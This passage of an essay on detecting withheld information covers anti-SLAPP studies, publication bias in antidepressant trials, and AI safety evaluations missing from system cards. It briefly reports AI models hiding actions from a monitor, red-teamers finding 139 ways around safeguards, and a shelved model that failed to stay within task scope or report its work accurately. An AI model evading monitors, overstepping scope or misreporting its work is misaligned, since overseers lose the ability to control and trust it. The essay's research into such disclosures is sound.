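If any of these steps fails, something other than speech must have caused the change. Chen, Li and Li (2025) argue in *Freedom of Expression and Stock Price Crash Risk* that managers who can silence critics will hide bad news until they no longer can, and then it comes out all at once and the share price collapses. If critics can speak earlier, the news should come out in smaller pieces. Chen, Li and Li found that anti-SLAPP laws reduced crash risk for firms headquartered in the states that passed them, and reduced it more where bad news could spread widely. They also found that media coverage became more negative, which is some evidence for the second step as well as the last.

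Guernsey and colleagues found that the annual return investors demand for holding a firm's shares fell by 0.455 percentage points, from an average of 6.6%. Their event-time tests showed no difference in trends before the laws, and the effect disappeared when they assigned adoption dates to states at random. They also found that the timing of the laws was unrelated to a state's economy or politics, which makes a hidden common cause less likely.

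These studies support one another less than independent studies would. They use overlapping sets of laws and dates, so another change in the same states at the same time could bias all their results. Researchers who test enough outcomes against the same laws will also find some effects by chance. The next study used a stricter significance threshold to reduce these chance findings, but that doesn't correct for other changes that coincided with the laws.

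### Toxic releases

In *Silencing Pollution*, Chen, Ke and Kuang asked whether companies pollute less when people can criticise them more safely. American factories above a certain size must report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency each year. The researchers added up each company's releases and compared companies in states that passed an anti-SLAPP law with companies in states that still hadn't passed one five years later.

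The sample has 118,287 observations from 1990 to 2019, but they come from only 1,600 companies. A company in a state without a law can serve as a comparison for several other states' laws, and its observations are counted again each time. Only about 3.5% of the observations describe a company after its state passed a law.

Chen, Ke and Kuang estimate that the laws reduced total toxic releases by about 41%, and releases relative to sales by about 18%. Those two figures are hard to reconcile. If both were right, sales must have fallen by about 28%:

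(1 − 0.41) ÷ (1 − 0.18) = 0.72.

Yet the researchers found no significant fall in production, employment or three other measures of economic activity.

The most likely explanation is how the researchers handled zeros. The percentages come from logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, but at least a quarter of the observations record no releases. The researchers presumably added 1 to every figure before taking the logarithm, which is common practice. On that scale, a company that halves its releases falls by 0.7, while one that goes from 14,570 pounds (the median) to zero falls by 9.6. If one company in 18 went from the median to zero and the rest changed nothing, the average would fall by 0.53, the figure from which the 41% is calculated. A company might report zero because it cleaned up, or because it sold a factory or fell below the size at which it has to report.

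The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Chen, Ke and Kuang also found a reduction with a method that can handle zeros, and the event-time plot shows fairly similar trends before the laws. Their placebo test is less reassuring because it assigned imaginary laws to randomly chosen companies rather than to whole states. Companies in the same state share an economy and regulators, so the random groups would vary less than real states do, and the test could make a real difference between states look more unusual than it was.

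They also found that after the laws, the media published more environmental news about the affected companies, and its tone was more negative. But nobody has linked this to the fall in releases by showing that the companies that drew more criticism, or had most reason to expect it, were the ones that cut their releases because of it.

Stricter environmental enforcement in the same states could also explain the fall. The effect was larger where environmental groups were more active, as one would expect if speech were responsible, but those states may also be more likely to tighten enforcement. A useful test would compare factories in the same state that belong to companies with headquarters in different states. The factories would face the same state inspectors, but Chen, Ke and Kuang assign each company the anti-SLAPP law of the state where it has its headquarters.

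### Construction in Canada

Freer criticism could also have costs. Schaufele (2022), in *Chilling Effects from Anti-SLAPP Laws*, studied whether such laws discourage building, since a typical SLAPP pits a property developer against residents who oppose a project. His model shows how a threat can work without leaving a lawsuit to count. A developer will sue a group of protesters if

αD + (β − γ)v − c > 0,

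where α is the chance of winning the lawsuit, D the damages, v the value of the project and c the cost of suing. The project goes ahead with probability β if the developer sues and γ if he doesn't.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the lawsuit would cost the developer $300,000 and bring in only $20,000 in expected damages. He would still sue if the residents protested, because suing would raise the chance of completing his $10 million project from 60% to 70%, which is worth $1 million. The residents value stopping the project at $500,000. If they protest and he sues, they have a 30% chance of stopping it, worth $150,000 to them, and face $200,000 in legal costs. They therefore stay quiet, and he never has to sue. After an anti-SLAPP law removes the threat of a lawsuit, they protest, and the project's chance of going ahead falls from 100% to 60%.

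Schaufele then compared monthly construction investment in 35 Canadian cities between 2011 and 2021. He reports in his abstract that the laws reduced investment by roughly $80 million a month in each city, but gives $60 million in his introduction. His main table supports the $60 million figure in one version of the analysis and gives $99 million in another. The $80 million figure is his reading of the event-time plot. Estimates from other versions in the appendix vary much more. The percentages below are calculated from his results in logarithms.

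| What the analysis allows for | Change in dollars per city per month | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences between provinces, and changes common to all | −$62 million | −26% |
| A separate level for each province in each year | −$99 million | −43% |
| Population and unemployment, by matching similar cities | −$23 million (not significant) | −12% (not significant) |
| Lasting differences between cities, and changes common to all | −$247 million | +30% |

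In the last row, the sign depends on whether one measures in dollars or percentages, which can happen because cities differ so much in size. If investment grows by 10% everywhere, it rises by $100 million in a city that started at $1 billion and by $10 million in one that started at $100 million. The trends are then parallel in percentages but not in dollars.

Only two provinces changed their laws during the period, Ontario in 2016 and British Columbia in 2019, so anything else that affected their largest housing markets could distort the results. The version that gives $99 million is particularly hard to interpret because Ontario's law took effect in January, so Ontario had no calendar year with months both before and after the change.

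The size of the effect is also suspicious. A loss of $62 million a month in each of the 18 affected cities comes to about $13 billion a year. By comparison, the development behind Canada's leading anti-SLAPP case had 91 lots worth about $36 million in total. Only five of the 52 anti-SLAPP motions that Ontario's courts considered between 2016 and 2021 involved developers. Schaufele answers that the mere threat of protest can make a developer give up before anyone protests. That is possible, but his theory is then compatible with more protests, fewer or no change, so the data on speech could hardly count against it.

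His evidence on speech comes from the United States, so it doesn't show that anyone in Ontario objected to a building. He found that after a state passed an anti-SLAPP law, the average tone of news and other public expression about events there was 33 percentage points less likely to be positive in a given month. That effect seems far too large for a rule about dismissing lawsuits, especially since the data cover much more than disputes a SLAPP could silence.

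Even the effect on housing is ambiguous. In a longer dataset, developers started about 119 fewer single-family houses per city each month after the laws, but 288 more apartments. If residents had become freer to object, they may have changed what developers built rather than how much.

### When a sudden rise reveals an earlier silence

Misconduct in a town council usually changes slowly, and so do a newspaper's habits. If accusations against councillors jump within months of a new anti-SLAPP law, while criticism of people who never sue stays the same, few causes other than the law would act so quickly and selectively.

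Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that fear of lawsuits was keeping many stories out of the papers. After the law changes, she sees a jump in published stories. A jump that large has a 50% chance of happening if she is right and a 5% chance if she isn't. The likelihood ratio is 10, so her probability rises to 81%. But if legislators passed the law in response to a scandal that had also set reporters digging, the jump might have had a 40% chance of happening without any earlier fear. The ratio would then be 1.25, and her probability would rise only to 35%.

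A researcher can learn more from the dates of the events in stories published after the law changes. A story published in March about a contract signed in February may describe something that had only just happened. But if half of the new stories concern contracts signed years earlier, and reporters already had the documents, the newspapers had material they did not publish. Similarly, a worker who left her job before her state narrowed non-disclosure agreements, and reviewed it only afterwards, had something to report earlier. Held-back stories should also produce a surge that fades as newspapers use up their old material, leaving a smaller permanent increase from new events.

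A rise in reports is weaker evidence that fear had kept people silent if the new law compels them to speak. When a government starts requiring companies to report accidents or AI incidents, reports may increase simply because companies hadn't bothered to file them before. Some of the new accusations may also be false, so the researcher would have to check a sample to estimate how much of the earlier silence was harmful.

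The absence of a rise is even harder to interpret. People may not know that the law has changed, or they may still fear losing their jobs. A newsroom that has avoided a subject for years may have no old drafts to publish and nobody with the contacts to start a new investigation, so its first stories could take years to appear.

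## Comparing internal records with what was released

If somebody kept a list of everything an organisation started, a researcher can check each item against what was released and count the ones that never appeared. By contrast, when accusations increase after a change in the law, she learns that some were missing before but can only estimate how many.

The best lists of tests are made before anyone knows the results. Suppose the invented chemical firm that tests the river below its plant registers 40 tests with a regulator in January and has published 25 reports a year later. A researcher can see that 15 are missing, whatever the firm says about them. If the firm had drawn up the list in December instead, it could have left out the 15 tests whose results it disliked, and publishing 25 reports out of 25 would have looked like full disclosure. An early list can also record what the firm planned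 to measure, so a researcher will notice if a planned mercury test leads to a report about acidity instead. A public commitment to run particular tests, such as some AI developers have made, can partly serve the same purpose.

Even a perfect register omits work that nobody began. If the firm's managers stop testing for mercury because they fear the result, the register will contain no mercury test to compare with what the firm released.

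Scientists have worried about unpublished results for decades. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) recounts that the psychologist Robert Rosenthal called this the "file drawer problem" in 1979. His worst case was a field in which no treatment works. About 5% of its studies would find an effect by chance and be published, and the other 95% would stay in researchers' drawers.

### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files

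*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) used Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records to identify unpublished antidepressant trials. American drug companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use to support an application to sell a drug, and specify beforehand how they will measure the result. Afterwards they submit the raw data, which FDA statisticians use to check the companies' analyses.

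The researchers took all 74 trials in the FDA's reviews that compared one of 12 antidepressants with a placebo as a short-term treatment for depression, at doses the agency later approved. The trials had 12,564 patients in total. To find a publication for each trial, they searched two databases and the references of review articles, then telephoned or emailed the manufacturer, and finally sent it a certified letter with a deadline for reply. They counted a trial as unpublished only if none of these steps turned up a publication. They called a trial questionable if the FDA had judged it neither positive nor clearly negative.

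| FDA's verdict | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive, against the FDA's verdict | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Of the 51 published articles, 48 (94%) reported success, but in the FDA's files, 38 of 74 trials (51%) were successful.

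A simple count of articles would miss the 11 recast trials. In each, the drug had shown no significant benefit on the measure the company had chosen in advance, and the article presented a different result as if it had been the main one. Nine of the articles left out the original measure altogether. Turner and colleagues could recognise this only because the FDA's files recorded the original plan.

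They also compared effect sizes. An effect size here is the gap between the average result on the drug and the average result on the placebo, divided by the standard deviation of patients' results. It averaged 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals:

0.41 ÷ 0.31 = 1.32, an inflation of 32%.

The inflation ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs. In the FDA's own data, the average effect was 0.31 across all trials and 0.37 across the published ones, while the journal articles reported an average of 0.41. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore accounts for roughly 60% of the exaggeration, and the favorable way the articles presented the other trials accounts for the rest. Every drug still did better than a placebo when the researchers pooled all its trials.

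The comparison isn't perfect. Turner and colleagues ignored articles that covered several trials at once, so some of the 23 "unpublished" trials had probably appeared in a combined form. A regulator's files can have gaps too. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* reports that when researchers asked the FDA for its data on six antidepressants, the files they received lacked the average changes for nine sound trials that had failed to show a significant benefit. The request also couldn't cover trials that companies ran after the FDA approved a drug.

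Companies may have become more open since then. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* added 31 trials of newer antidepressants to the original 74. Of all 105, companies or their researchers had published 98% of the positive trials and 48% of those that were not positive. Subtracting the older counts suggests that about 11 of the 16 newer trials that were not positive reached a journal, compared with 14 of the 36 older ones. The newer figures are approximate because the two studies seem to have classified at least one trial differently. The problem extends well beyond antidepressants, as *Reporting bias in medical research* found examples in the treatment of 40 medical conditions.

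### Why results go missing

Turner and colleagues say they don't know why the trials went unpublished. Companies may never have submitted them, journals may have rejected them, or both. The counts are consistent with drug companies hiding their failures, but don't prove that they did.

Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits could separate these stages in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (2014) because they had a list of experiments from Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences, a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation. The programme lets researchers compete to run experiments within surveys of representative samples of Americans. Other academics review every proposal first, so the failures on the list aren't just bad studies. Franco and colleagues traced 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012, searching online and then emailing the researchers behind more than 100 studies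 they couldn't find.

About 60% of the experiments with strong results had reached print, but only 20% of those with null results, where most or all of the researchers' hypotheses had failed. The loss mostly happened before any editor was involved. The authors of 65% of the null results had never written them up, while almost everyone with strong results had. Among experiments that somebody did write up, the chances of publication were similar:

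null results: 0.20 ÷ 0.35 = 57%

strong results: about 0.60 ÷ 0.95 = 63%

Franco and colleagues received 26 detailed emails from researchers who had found a null result and not written it up. Fifteen thought no journal would publish it, even if they found it interesting. Nine had made writing it up a lower priority and worked on something else. Two eventually published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples. This may have misled readers more than publishing nothing would have.

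None of these people describes a threat. An author who doesn't write up an experiment because she expects a rejection is saving herself a few months of work, and calling that self-censorship would stretch the term. Still, null results made up about 22% of all the experiments, about 34% of those never published, and about 70% of those never written up. A researcher who saw only the gaps could correctly infer that null results were overrepresented in them, but wrongly conclude that somebody must have been afraid.

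To find out about pressure from funders, an investigator has to ask the researchers. For *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021) contacted the researchers behind 208 trials of programmes to improve people's diet, exercise, sexual health, or use of tobacco, alcohol and drugs. They asked whether the funder of that trial had done any of seven things, such as delaying the results until after an election or asking the researchers to alter their conclusions. Half of those contacted took part, and 18 of the 98 who answered these questions reported at least one. The most common, reported by nine people, was a funder's reluctance to publish results it considered unfavourable. The survey didn't establish whether these funders blocked publication or only expressed disappointment.

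If no nonrespondent had experienced pressure, the share would be 9%, and if all of them had, it would be 59%. A more serious problem is that the sample came from published trials, so the researchers could learn of an attempt at suppression only if it had at least partly failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that funders try to suppress 40 out of 100 trials and keep 20 of those from being published. The other 80 appear in journals, and a survey of their authors finds pressure on 20 of the 80, or 25%, although funders tried to suppress 40% of all the trials.

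This makes one of the results hard to interpret. Nobody whose trial had only industry funding reported pressure, while 28% of those with funding from government bodies other than research agencies did. Companies may really interfere less, the sample may have included too few industry trials to tell, or companies may be better at keeping unwelcome trials from reaching a journal.

Some research also goes unpublished because of contract terms. McCrabb and colleagues note that many Australian government grants require researchers to get the funder's approval before they publish. Delaying publication can matter as much as never publishing. McCrabb and colleagues cite an inquiry by Stephen Sedley, a former British judge, who found that Parliament had decided whether to set a minimum price for alcohol without important findings that the Department of Health had deliberately delayed. A researcher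 who checked the register a few years later would have found nothing missing.

A stronger survey would combine the two approaches by starting from a register and asking the researchers who ran the unpublished studies what had happened. Some would refuse to answer, but whoever conducted the survey would at least know how many had refused and which studies they had run.

### Posts that people typed and didn't send

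Software can record hesitation that no register would capture. In *Self-Censorship on Facebook*, Das and Kramer (2013) measured what they called last-minute self-censorship among 3.9 million users in the United States and Britain over 17 days in July 2012. The software counted a post or comment as censored if someone typed at least five characters into the box and didn't share anything within ten minutes. It sent Facebook only the fact that the person had entered text, not the text itself.

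By this measure, 71% of users censored something during the 17 days. They held back 33% of the posts they began and 13% of the comments. The rate was highest for posts to groups, at 38%, and lower for posts on a friend's page, at 25%.

These numbers are large, but Das and Kramer expected false positives to have inflated them. Someone who typed "Does anyone know a good plumber" and then remembered one would count as self-censoring. So would someone who stopped typing to answer the phone, or who posted after 11 minutes. The count also misses anyone who decided against posting before typing anything, as people probably do with the subjects that frighten them most.

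Nobody recorded the text, so we can't tell from the data how many of the unsent posts were like the plumber's. Sleeper, Balebako and colleagues provide a little evidence in a smaller study, *The Post that Wasn't* (2013). They asked 18 Facebook users to send a text message whenever they thought of posting something and decided against it, and later interviewed them about 122 of these items. One man held back a cheerful Monday-morning message because it wasn't creative enough. A woman didn't post an article about divorce because she had religious friends and wanted to avoid a long argument.

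The most common reason for holding back a post, which applied to about a third of the items, was that it didn't fit how the person wanted to appear. The other reasons, which were avoiding an argument, not wanting to offend, thinking the post boring, and inconvenience, each applied to roughly a fifth. Avoiding an argument is clearly self-censorship and inconvenience clearly isn't, but concern about appearance is harder to classify because looking silly is a feared consequence of a kind. A researcher's estimate could roughly double or halve depending on whether she counts it. The proportions wouldn't transfer well to Facebook as a whole, because Sleeper and colleagues recruited only people who said they often held things back.

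Fear of legal trouble isn't among the five categories. A newsroom's editing software would be a much better place to look for it, if the software kept the text and dates of deleted drafts and the editor's comments on them.

### What libel records contain

Newspapers don't register their investigations before knowing the outcome, so nobody can study libel quite as Turner and colleagues studied antidepressants. Court files are the easiest records to find, and they can show what a newspaper printed, who objected, what each side argued, and sometimes what it cost. But people can sue for libel only after publication, so these files almost always concern stories that editors did not withhold.

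Court files are an incomplete record even of disputes. Townend reports in *Defamation's 'chilling effect'* that claimants issued 165 defamation claims at the Royal Courts of Justice in London in 2011, and that only two full trials led to a judgment that year. These courts hear most defamation cases in England and Wales. The Ministry of Justice acknowledged in 2012 that it had no official figures on how many defamation cases reached a full trial and no reliable data on disputes that ended before court. It also couldn't find out how much media organisations spent on advice about whether to publish.

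The few cases that go to trial are unlikely to be typical. If both sides can see who would win, they usually settle, so trials tend to involve claims with uncertain outcomes and people who can afford to lose. If a poor website quickly deletes a true story about a rich man, that case won't reach trial.

The number of lawsuits can even fall because fear has grown. In an invented example, newspapers have 1,000 legally risky stories a year. Their editors drop 300 and print 700, and one in 100 printed stories leads to a claim, for a total of seven. Then a court awards enormous damages in a well-known case. The next year, editors drop 700 and print 300, and there are three claims. Someone who looked only at court records would conclude that the libel problem had shrunk by more than half, even though editors were dropping more than twice as many stories.

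Counts of injunctions look more promising because they can include stories stopped before publication, but they mostly reflect disputes about privacy and confidential information, since courts rarely grant injunctions for libel. They also leave out stories that publishers drop when someone threatens to seek an injunction, like the one about consultants' pay that *Schools Week* abandoned.

Threat letters are closer to the point where editors give in. A letter usually has a date, a sender and a complaint about particular words, so a researcher can compare the article before and after it arrived. If she had every letter that a group of newspapers received in a year, she could calculate how often a threat led to a change without a lawsuit. But publishers rarely disclose such letters and may not keep them, and some threats arrive by telephone. Townend suggested that academics and lawyers set up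 a legal support service for journalists, modelled on one at Harvard. The new service could record threats as people brought them in. But publishers who quietly delete an article don't need a lawyer, so the service would mostly record threats that people wanted to resist.

A newsroom's closest equivalent to a register is probably the file of notes from the lawyer who reads risky stories before they run. A researcher with access could take every story the lawyer saw in a year, compare the reporter's draft with any printed version, and sort the stories into those that ran unchanged, those that lost an accusation or a name, and those that never ran. This would reveal softening in the same way that the FDA's files revealed recast trials.

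A researcher who compares a newspaper's drafts with its published stories still needs to know whether the cuts were justified, and the lawyer's note may say only "take out". She could give the drafts and the supporting evidence to experienced editors who don't know what the newspaper did, and ask them which accusations were sound. Getting access is the main obstacle, since legal advice is normally confidential. Small sites without a lawyer have no such notes.

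### Leaks and documents from lawsuits

Civil courts in England and the United States require each side to give the other relevant documents, which can include drafts and internal emails. An American official who sues a newspaper for libel has a particular reason to want them, because he must prove what the newspaper knew or suspected. The emails about his story may also mention other stories that the newspaper dropped.

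A draft obtained this way is much better evidence than an editor's memory. It shows what the item contained and when, and an accompanying email may explain why it never ran. If the email reads "we can't afford another letter from his solicitors", there is little doubt that the story was dropped for fear of legal action.

Documents released through lawsuits and leaks are weak evidence of how often organisations suppress findings. Lawyers obtain documents only from organisations involved in a dispute, they ask for the ones that might help their client, and many cases settle before anything becomes public. Whistleblowers are even more selective. Suppose a chemical firm has 1,000 internal test reports and has suppressed 50 of them. An angry employee copies 20 documents, including 15 of the suppressed reports. Suppressed reports then make up 75% of the leak but only 5% of the firm's test reports.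 The leak proves that the firm withheld at least 15 reports, but a researcher can't reliably estimate the total from it.

A researcher can learn more from a leak if she knows how the leaker chose the documents. Someone who copied a whole folder without reading it has supplied a fairly representative sample of that folder, but not of the firm's records as a whole. The most useful document may be an index or a testing schedule, because it can show how many reports exist. If a leaked index lists reports numbered from 1 to 1,000 and the firm has published 950, then 50 are unpublished. A leak of 15 shocking reports would not reveal that total.

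The absence of incriminating documents means less in organisations that expect lawsuits. Staff who have seen a colleague's email read aloud in court may start to settle delicate matters in person, leaving a written record that looks more innocent the more careful they are.

### When there is no list

Researchers who have only the published studies can look for signs that others are missing. The most common tool is a funnel plot, a graph with each study's estimated effect on one axis and its precision on the other. Large studies should cluster around the true effect and small ones should scatter widely on both sides, forming a funnel. If researchers don't publish small studies with disappointing results, one side of the funnel's wide end will be empty.

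Suppose a treatment has a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations. A study with 1,000 people in each group will almost always find a significant benefit. A study with 50 in each group has a standard error of about 0.2, so its estimate must be at least 0.39 to be significant, which will happen about 17% of the time. If only significant studies appear in print, the small ones will show an average effect of about 0.5 and the large ones about 0.2. A reader who sees effects shrink as studies grow has reason to suspect that some small studies are missing.

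This assumes that small and large studies are estimating the same effect, but small trials might, for instance, recruit sicker patients who benefit more. The studies must also measure comparable outcomes, as Franco and colleagues point out, and there must be enough studies of different sizes to form a shape. That shape can change with the measure of precision.

The antidepressant trials offer a rare chance to test funnel plots where the missing trials are known. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* includes funnel plots of the published results, which showed no visible asymmetry for any of the 12 drugs, even though 23 of the 74 trials were missing. One likely reason is that the missing trials weren't especially small (a median of 146 patients, against 153 for the published ones), and a funnel plot mainly reveals a shortage of small studies. There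 were also only about four published trials per drug. A symmetrical funnel is therefore poor evidence that nothing is missing, and Turner and colleagues knew of no statistical test that could reliably detect selective reporting or rule it out.

Researchers can go further and use a selection model to estimate how much is missing. The researcher assumes a rule linking a study's result to its chance of publication, then looks for the true effect and the version of that rule that together best explain the published results. In a simplified, invented example, journals contain 40 significant studies and 10 that aren't. If the researcher assumes that every significant study gets published and that 40% of all studies should be significant, there were 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100 studies, and 50 are missing. If 60% should be significant, there were about 67, and only about 17 are missing. With a real model, the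 researcher estimates these quantities from the whole spread of published results, but must still assume what that spread would look like if nothing were left out.

It must also take the published results at face value. Suppose someone had applied this simple version to the antidepressant articles, and had somehow known that 51% of the trials were really positive. From the 48 apparently positive articles, she would have inferred that there were about 93 trials, with 42 missing. There were actually 74 trials, with 23 missing. Her estimate would have been far too high because about ten of those articles presented trials as positive when they weren't.

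None of this applies easily to newspapers. A clinical trial has a numerical result and a margin of error, and statistical theory predicts how such results should scatter. There is no comparable theory of how serious the accusations against a town's councillors should be, so a researcher can't tell from the spread of published accusations whether some are missing. Without a full list of stories or incidents, a researcher who wants to estimate how many are missing does better to find a second, independent source and check how much it overlaps with the first.

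## Looking for withheld AI safety evaluations

Before American drug companies run a trial they intend to send to the FDA, they register it. AI developers don't register their safety evaluations in advance, but they publish enough about their plans for a researcher to make a partial list of expected tests. The researcher can then compare that list with the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards.

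She can start with the developer's safety framework, a published policy that states which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Earlier system cards also help, since a developer that reported a test for its last three models would normally report it for the next one. Outside evaluators sometimes announce that they have tested a model. Laws and public pledges can add more items. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, gives its graders a guide to the relevant parts of the EU's AI code of practice and of state laws in California, New York and Illinois.

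A researcher needs the framework versions that applied when the developer tested the model, because frameworks change. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach certain danger thresholds. Developers can also remove tests from their frameworks. If a developer removes a test from its framework in March and from its system card in June, a researcher who consults only the June framework won't notice that the test is missing from the system card.

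She then marks how the developer reported each test. In this invented example, a developer publishes one card in spring and another for its next model in autumn.

| Expected test | Reason to expect it | Spring card | Autumn card | Mark for autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about toxic chemicals | Safety framework | 61% correct | 64% correct | Reported with numbers |
| Breaking into a simulated company network | Safety framework | 3 of 10 attempts succeeded | "Below our threshold" | Reported without numbers |
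| Helping novices with laboratory work | Public pledge | Score given | "We have given the result to the government and will not publish it" | Openly withheld |
| Hiding its actions from a monitor | Spring card | 6% of runs | Nothing | Not mentioned |

The last row stands out, but the researcher should also look closely at the hacking test. If the threshold is seven successes out of ten, the developer could truthfully write "below our threshold" whether the new model succeeded once or six times. She should also check whether the monitor test appears under another name, in the appendices or in a separate report before she counts it as missing.

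### Half a result

A developer can also leave out half of the test results readers need. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tests of what a model can do before the developer adds safeguards from tests of whether the safeguards work. It found that most developers reported only one or the other.

| Model | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
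| OpenAI's o1 | Reported | Reported |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 | Reported for a "low-refusal" version | Not reported |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 | Not reported | Reported, with limited detail |
| Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 | Not reported | Basic tests only |
| DeepSeek's R1 | Not reported | Not reported |

Meta said it had tested whether Llama 3.1 helps people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but it gave no numbers and reported only that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities".

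Bowen and colleagues showed why both halves matter by testing four models themselves. o1 and GPT-4o each answered 70–75% of questions about potentially dangerous chemistry correctly. When the researchers rewrote the questions as requests from someone trying to build a chemical weapon, GPT-4o complied with half and o1 with fewer than 15%. A reader who saw only the knowledge scores would have thought the two models equally risky.

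Outsiders can fill some gaps by testing the safeguards of any model the public can use. They usually can't test the version without safeguards, so Bowen and colleagues had to use questions harmless enough to get past the filters. A developer can therefore hide bad results about the unprotected model more easily than bad results about its safeguards, so a researcher should look hardest for results about the unprotected model.

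### Late reports

Such a gap can be filled later, as OpenAI's releases in early 2025 show. OpenAI had published both kinds of result for o1. When it launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, it described the underlying model as "medium" risk and promised a system card later. Anyone comparing the two releases that week would have found a whole set of tests missing for Deep Research. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, say that OpenAI published the card a few weeks after the launch.

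The gap was therefore a delay, though it mattered to people who used the tool in the meantime. Some accounts also kept reporting the gap after it had closed. In an article dated July, at least three months after the card appeared, Bowen and colleagues still described it as a promise. A table of missing tests needs a date beside each entry, and someone has to recheck the entries before repeating them.

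Google left a similar gap when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, which is what Google calls a system card. On 2 April a spokesperson told *Fortune* that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The report still hadn't come out a week later, when Nolan and Kahn published their article. Google published a card afterwards.

If Google's account is correct, it had run the tests and only the report was missing. The company had given people reason to expect one. In 2023 it joined a White House pledge to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. These were to cover safety evaluations, including tests for dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". At a summit in Seoul in 2024 it promised transparency again, except where this would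 increase risk or reveal commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. The passages Nolan and Kahn quote set no deadline, so although critics could reasonably call the report late, they couldn't identify a date on which Google had broken its promise.

Google also didn't answer when *Fortune* asked whether it had submitted the model to the British or American government institutes that test AI. This silence is a little more informative than most because it followed a direct question. Google had given the British institute earlier Gemini models, and a "yes" would have been good publicity. But an agreement with an institute might have restricted what Google could say, and press officers often leave questions unanswered for mundane reasons.

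### Weighing the reasons for a gap

The developer of the invented models may have left out the monitor test for several reasons. It may not have run the test, perhaps because the new model differs little from the old one. The work may be unfinished. The developer may have withheld a detailed result because it might show people how to evade the monitor. Or executives may have feared that the result would help competitors, put off customers or serve as evidence in court. This last fear is plausible. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, accusing it of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

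Security is the easiest of these reasons to admit. A developer can usually say, without helping anyone misuse the model, that it ran a test and is withholding the details. Under the Seoul pledge, companies should also give their home governments the details they can't make public, so a researcher can ask the government whether it received them. If the developer doesn't mention the test, security is less likely to be the explanation, though it remains possible when even the subject of the test would reveal sensitive information.

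The other reasons leave different traces, and a researcher can update her probabilities as they appear. Suppose she starts with the invented probabilities in the first column below. Then an employee mentions at a conference that the company started the test on the new model. That rules out the first explanation, and the probabilities of the others rise in proportion. Six more months pass without a published result. She thinks the chance of such a silence was 20% if the work was unfinished when the card came out, and 90% if the developer was withholding the result for either reason.

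| Explanation | At first | After the employee's remark | After six more months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not run | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Not finished | 25% | 50% | 18% |
| Withheld for security | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| Withheld for legal or commercial reasons | 20% | 40% | 65% |

The answer depends heavily on the first column. If she had started with 35% for unfinished work and 10% for legal or commercial reasons, she would have ended with 44% for the latter. Even 65% wouldn't mean a 65% chance of a frightening result, because a company may withhold a good result if the method behind it would help a competitor. The figure also doesn't separate lawyers' advice from a sales department's worries. Telling those apart would take an email or a witness.

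### The report with forty witnesses

In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days red-teaming AI systems (deliberately trying to make them misbehave) at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety organisation. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises an investigation by *WIRED* magazine into what happened next.

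The teams found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Meta's Llama, for instance, would tell people how to join terrorist groups if they asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems could be manipulated into revealing personal data or helping with cyberattacks. The organisers completed a report, but NIST didn't publish it. Several people familiar with the matter told *WIRED* that officials held it back to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and its parent, the Department of Commerce, declined to comment.

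The report almost certainly existed and stayed private. In a blog post called *unofficial publication* (2025), one participant says "the report we wrote" never came out, and adds that it was January 2025 and readers can draw their own conclusions.

The evidence for the political explanation is weaker because it comes from anonymous sources who disagree on the details. One participant blamed opposition to work on diversity and inclusion, while another theory was that the government had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden. If so, there was a fair chance that this report would stay unpublished whoever won the election, so its absence is weaker evidence that the change of government was responsible. None of these people mentioned fear of a lawsuit, although company representatives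 attended the exercise and some of the findings reflected badly on their products.

The exercise was part of a NIST programme called ARIA. NIST (2025) published a report in November on an ARIA pilot that combined red-teaming with other tests. This report could easily cover different work from the same programme, so it should count as the missing report, published late, only if it describes the Arlington exercise and the 139 methods.

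*WIRED* could find this case because dozens of outsiders had taken part, and the participants knew they had written a report. If four employees of one company had found the same 139 methods and their manager had withheld the results, far fewer people could have told a reporter. Known cases of withheld AI tests will therefore tend to involve outsiders, whether or not withholding is more common when outsiders take part.

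### GPT-6 Astra and the model that followed it

Tests of a model that a company decides not to release are easy to overlook, because nobody expects a system card for it. In September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its task and for telling users what work it had done.

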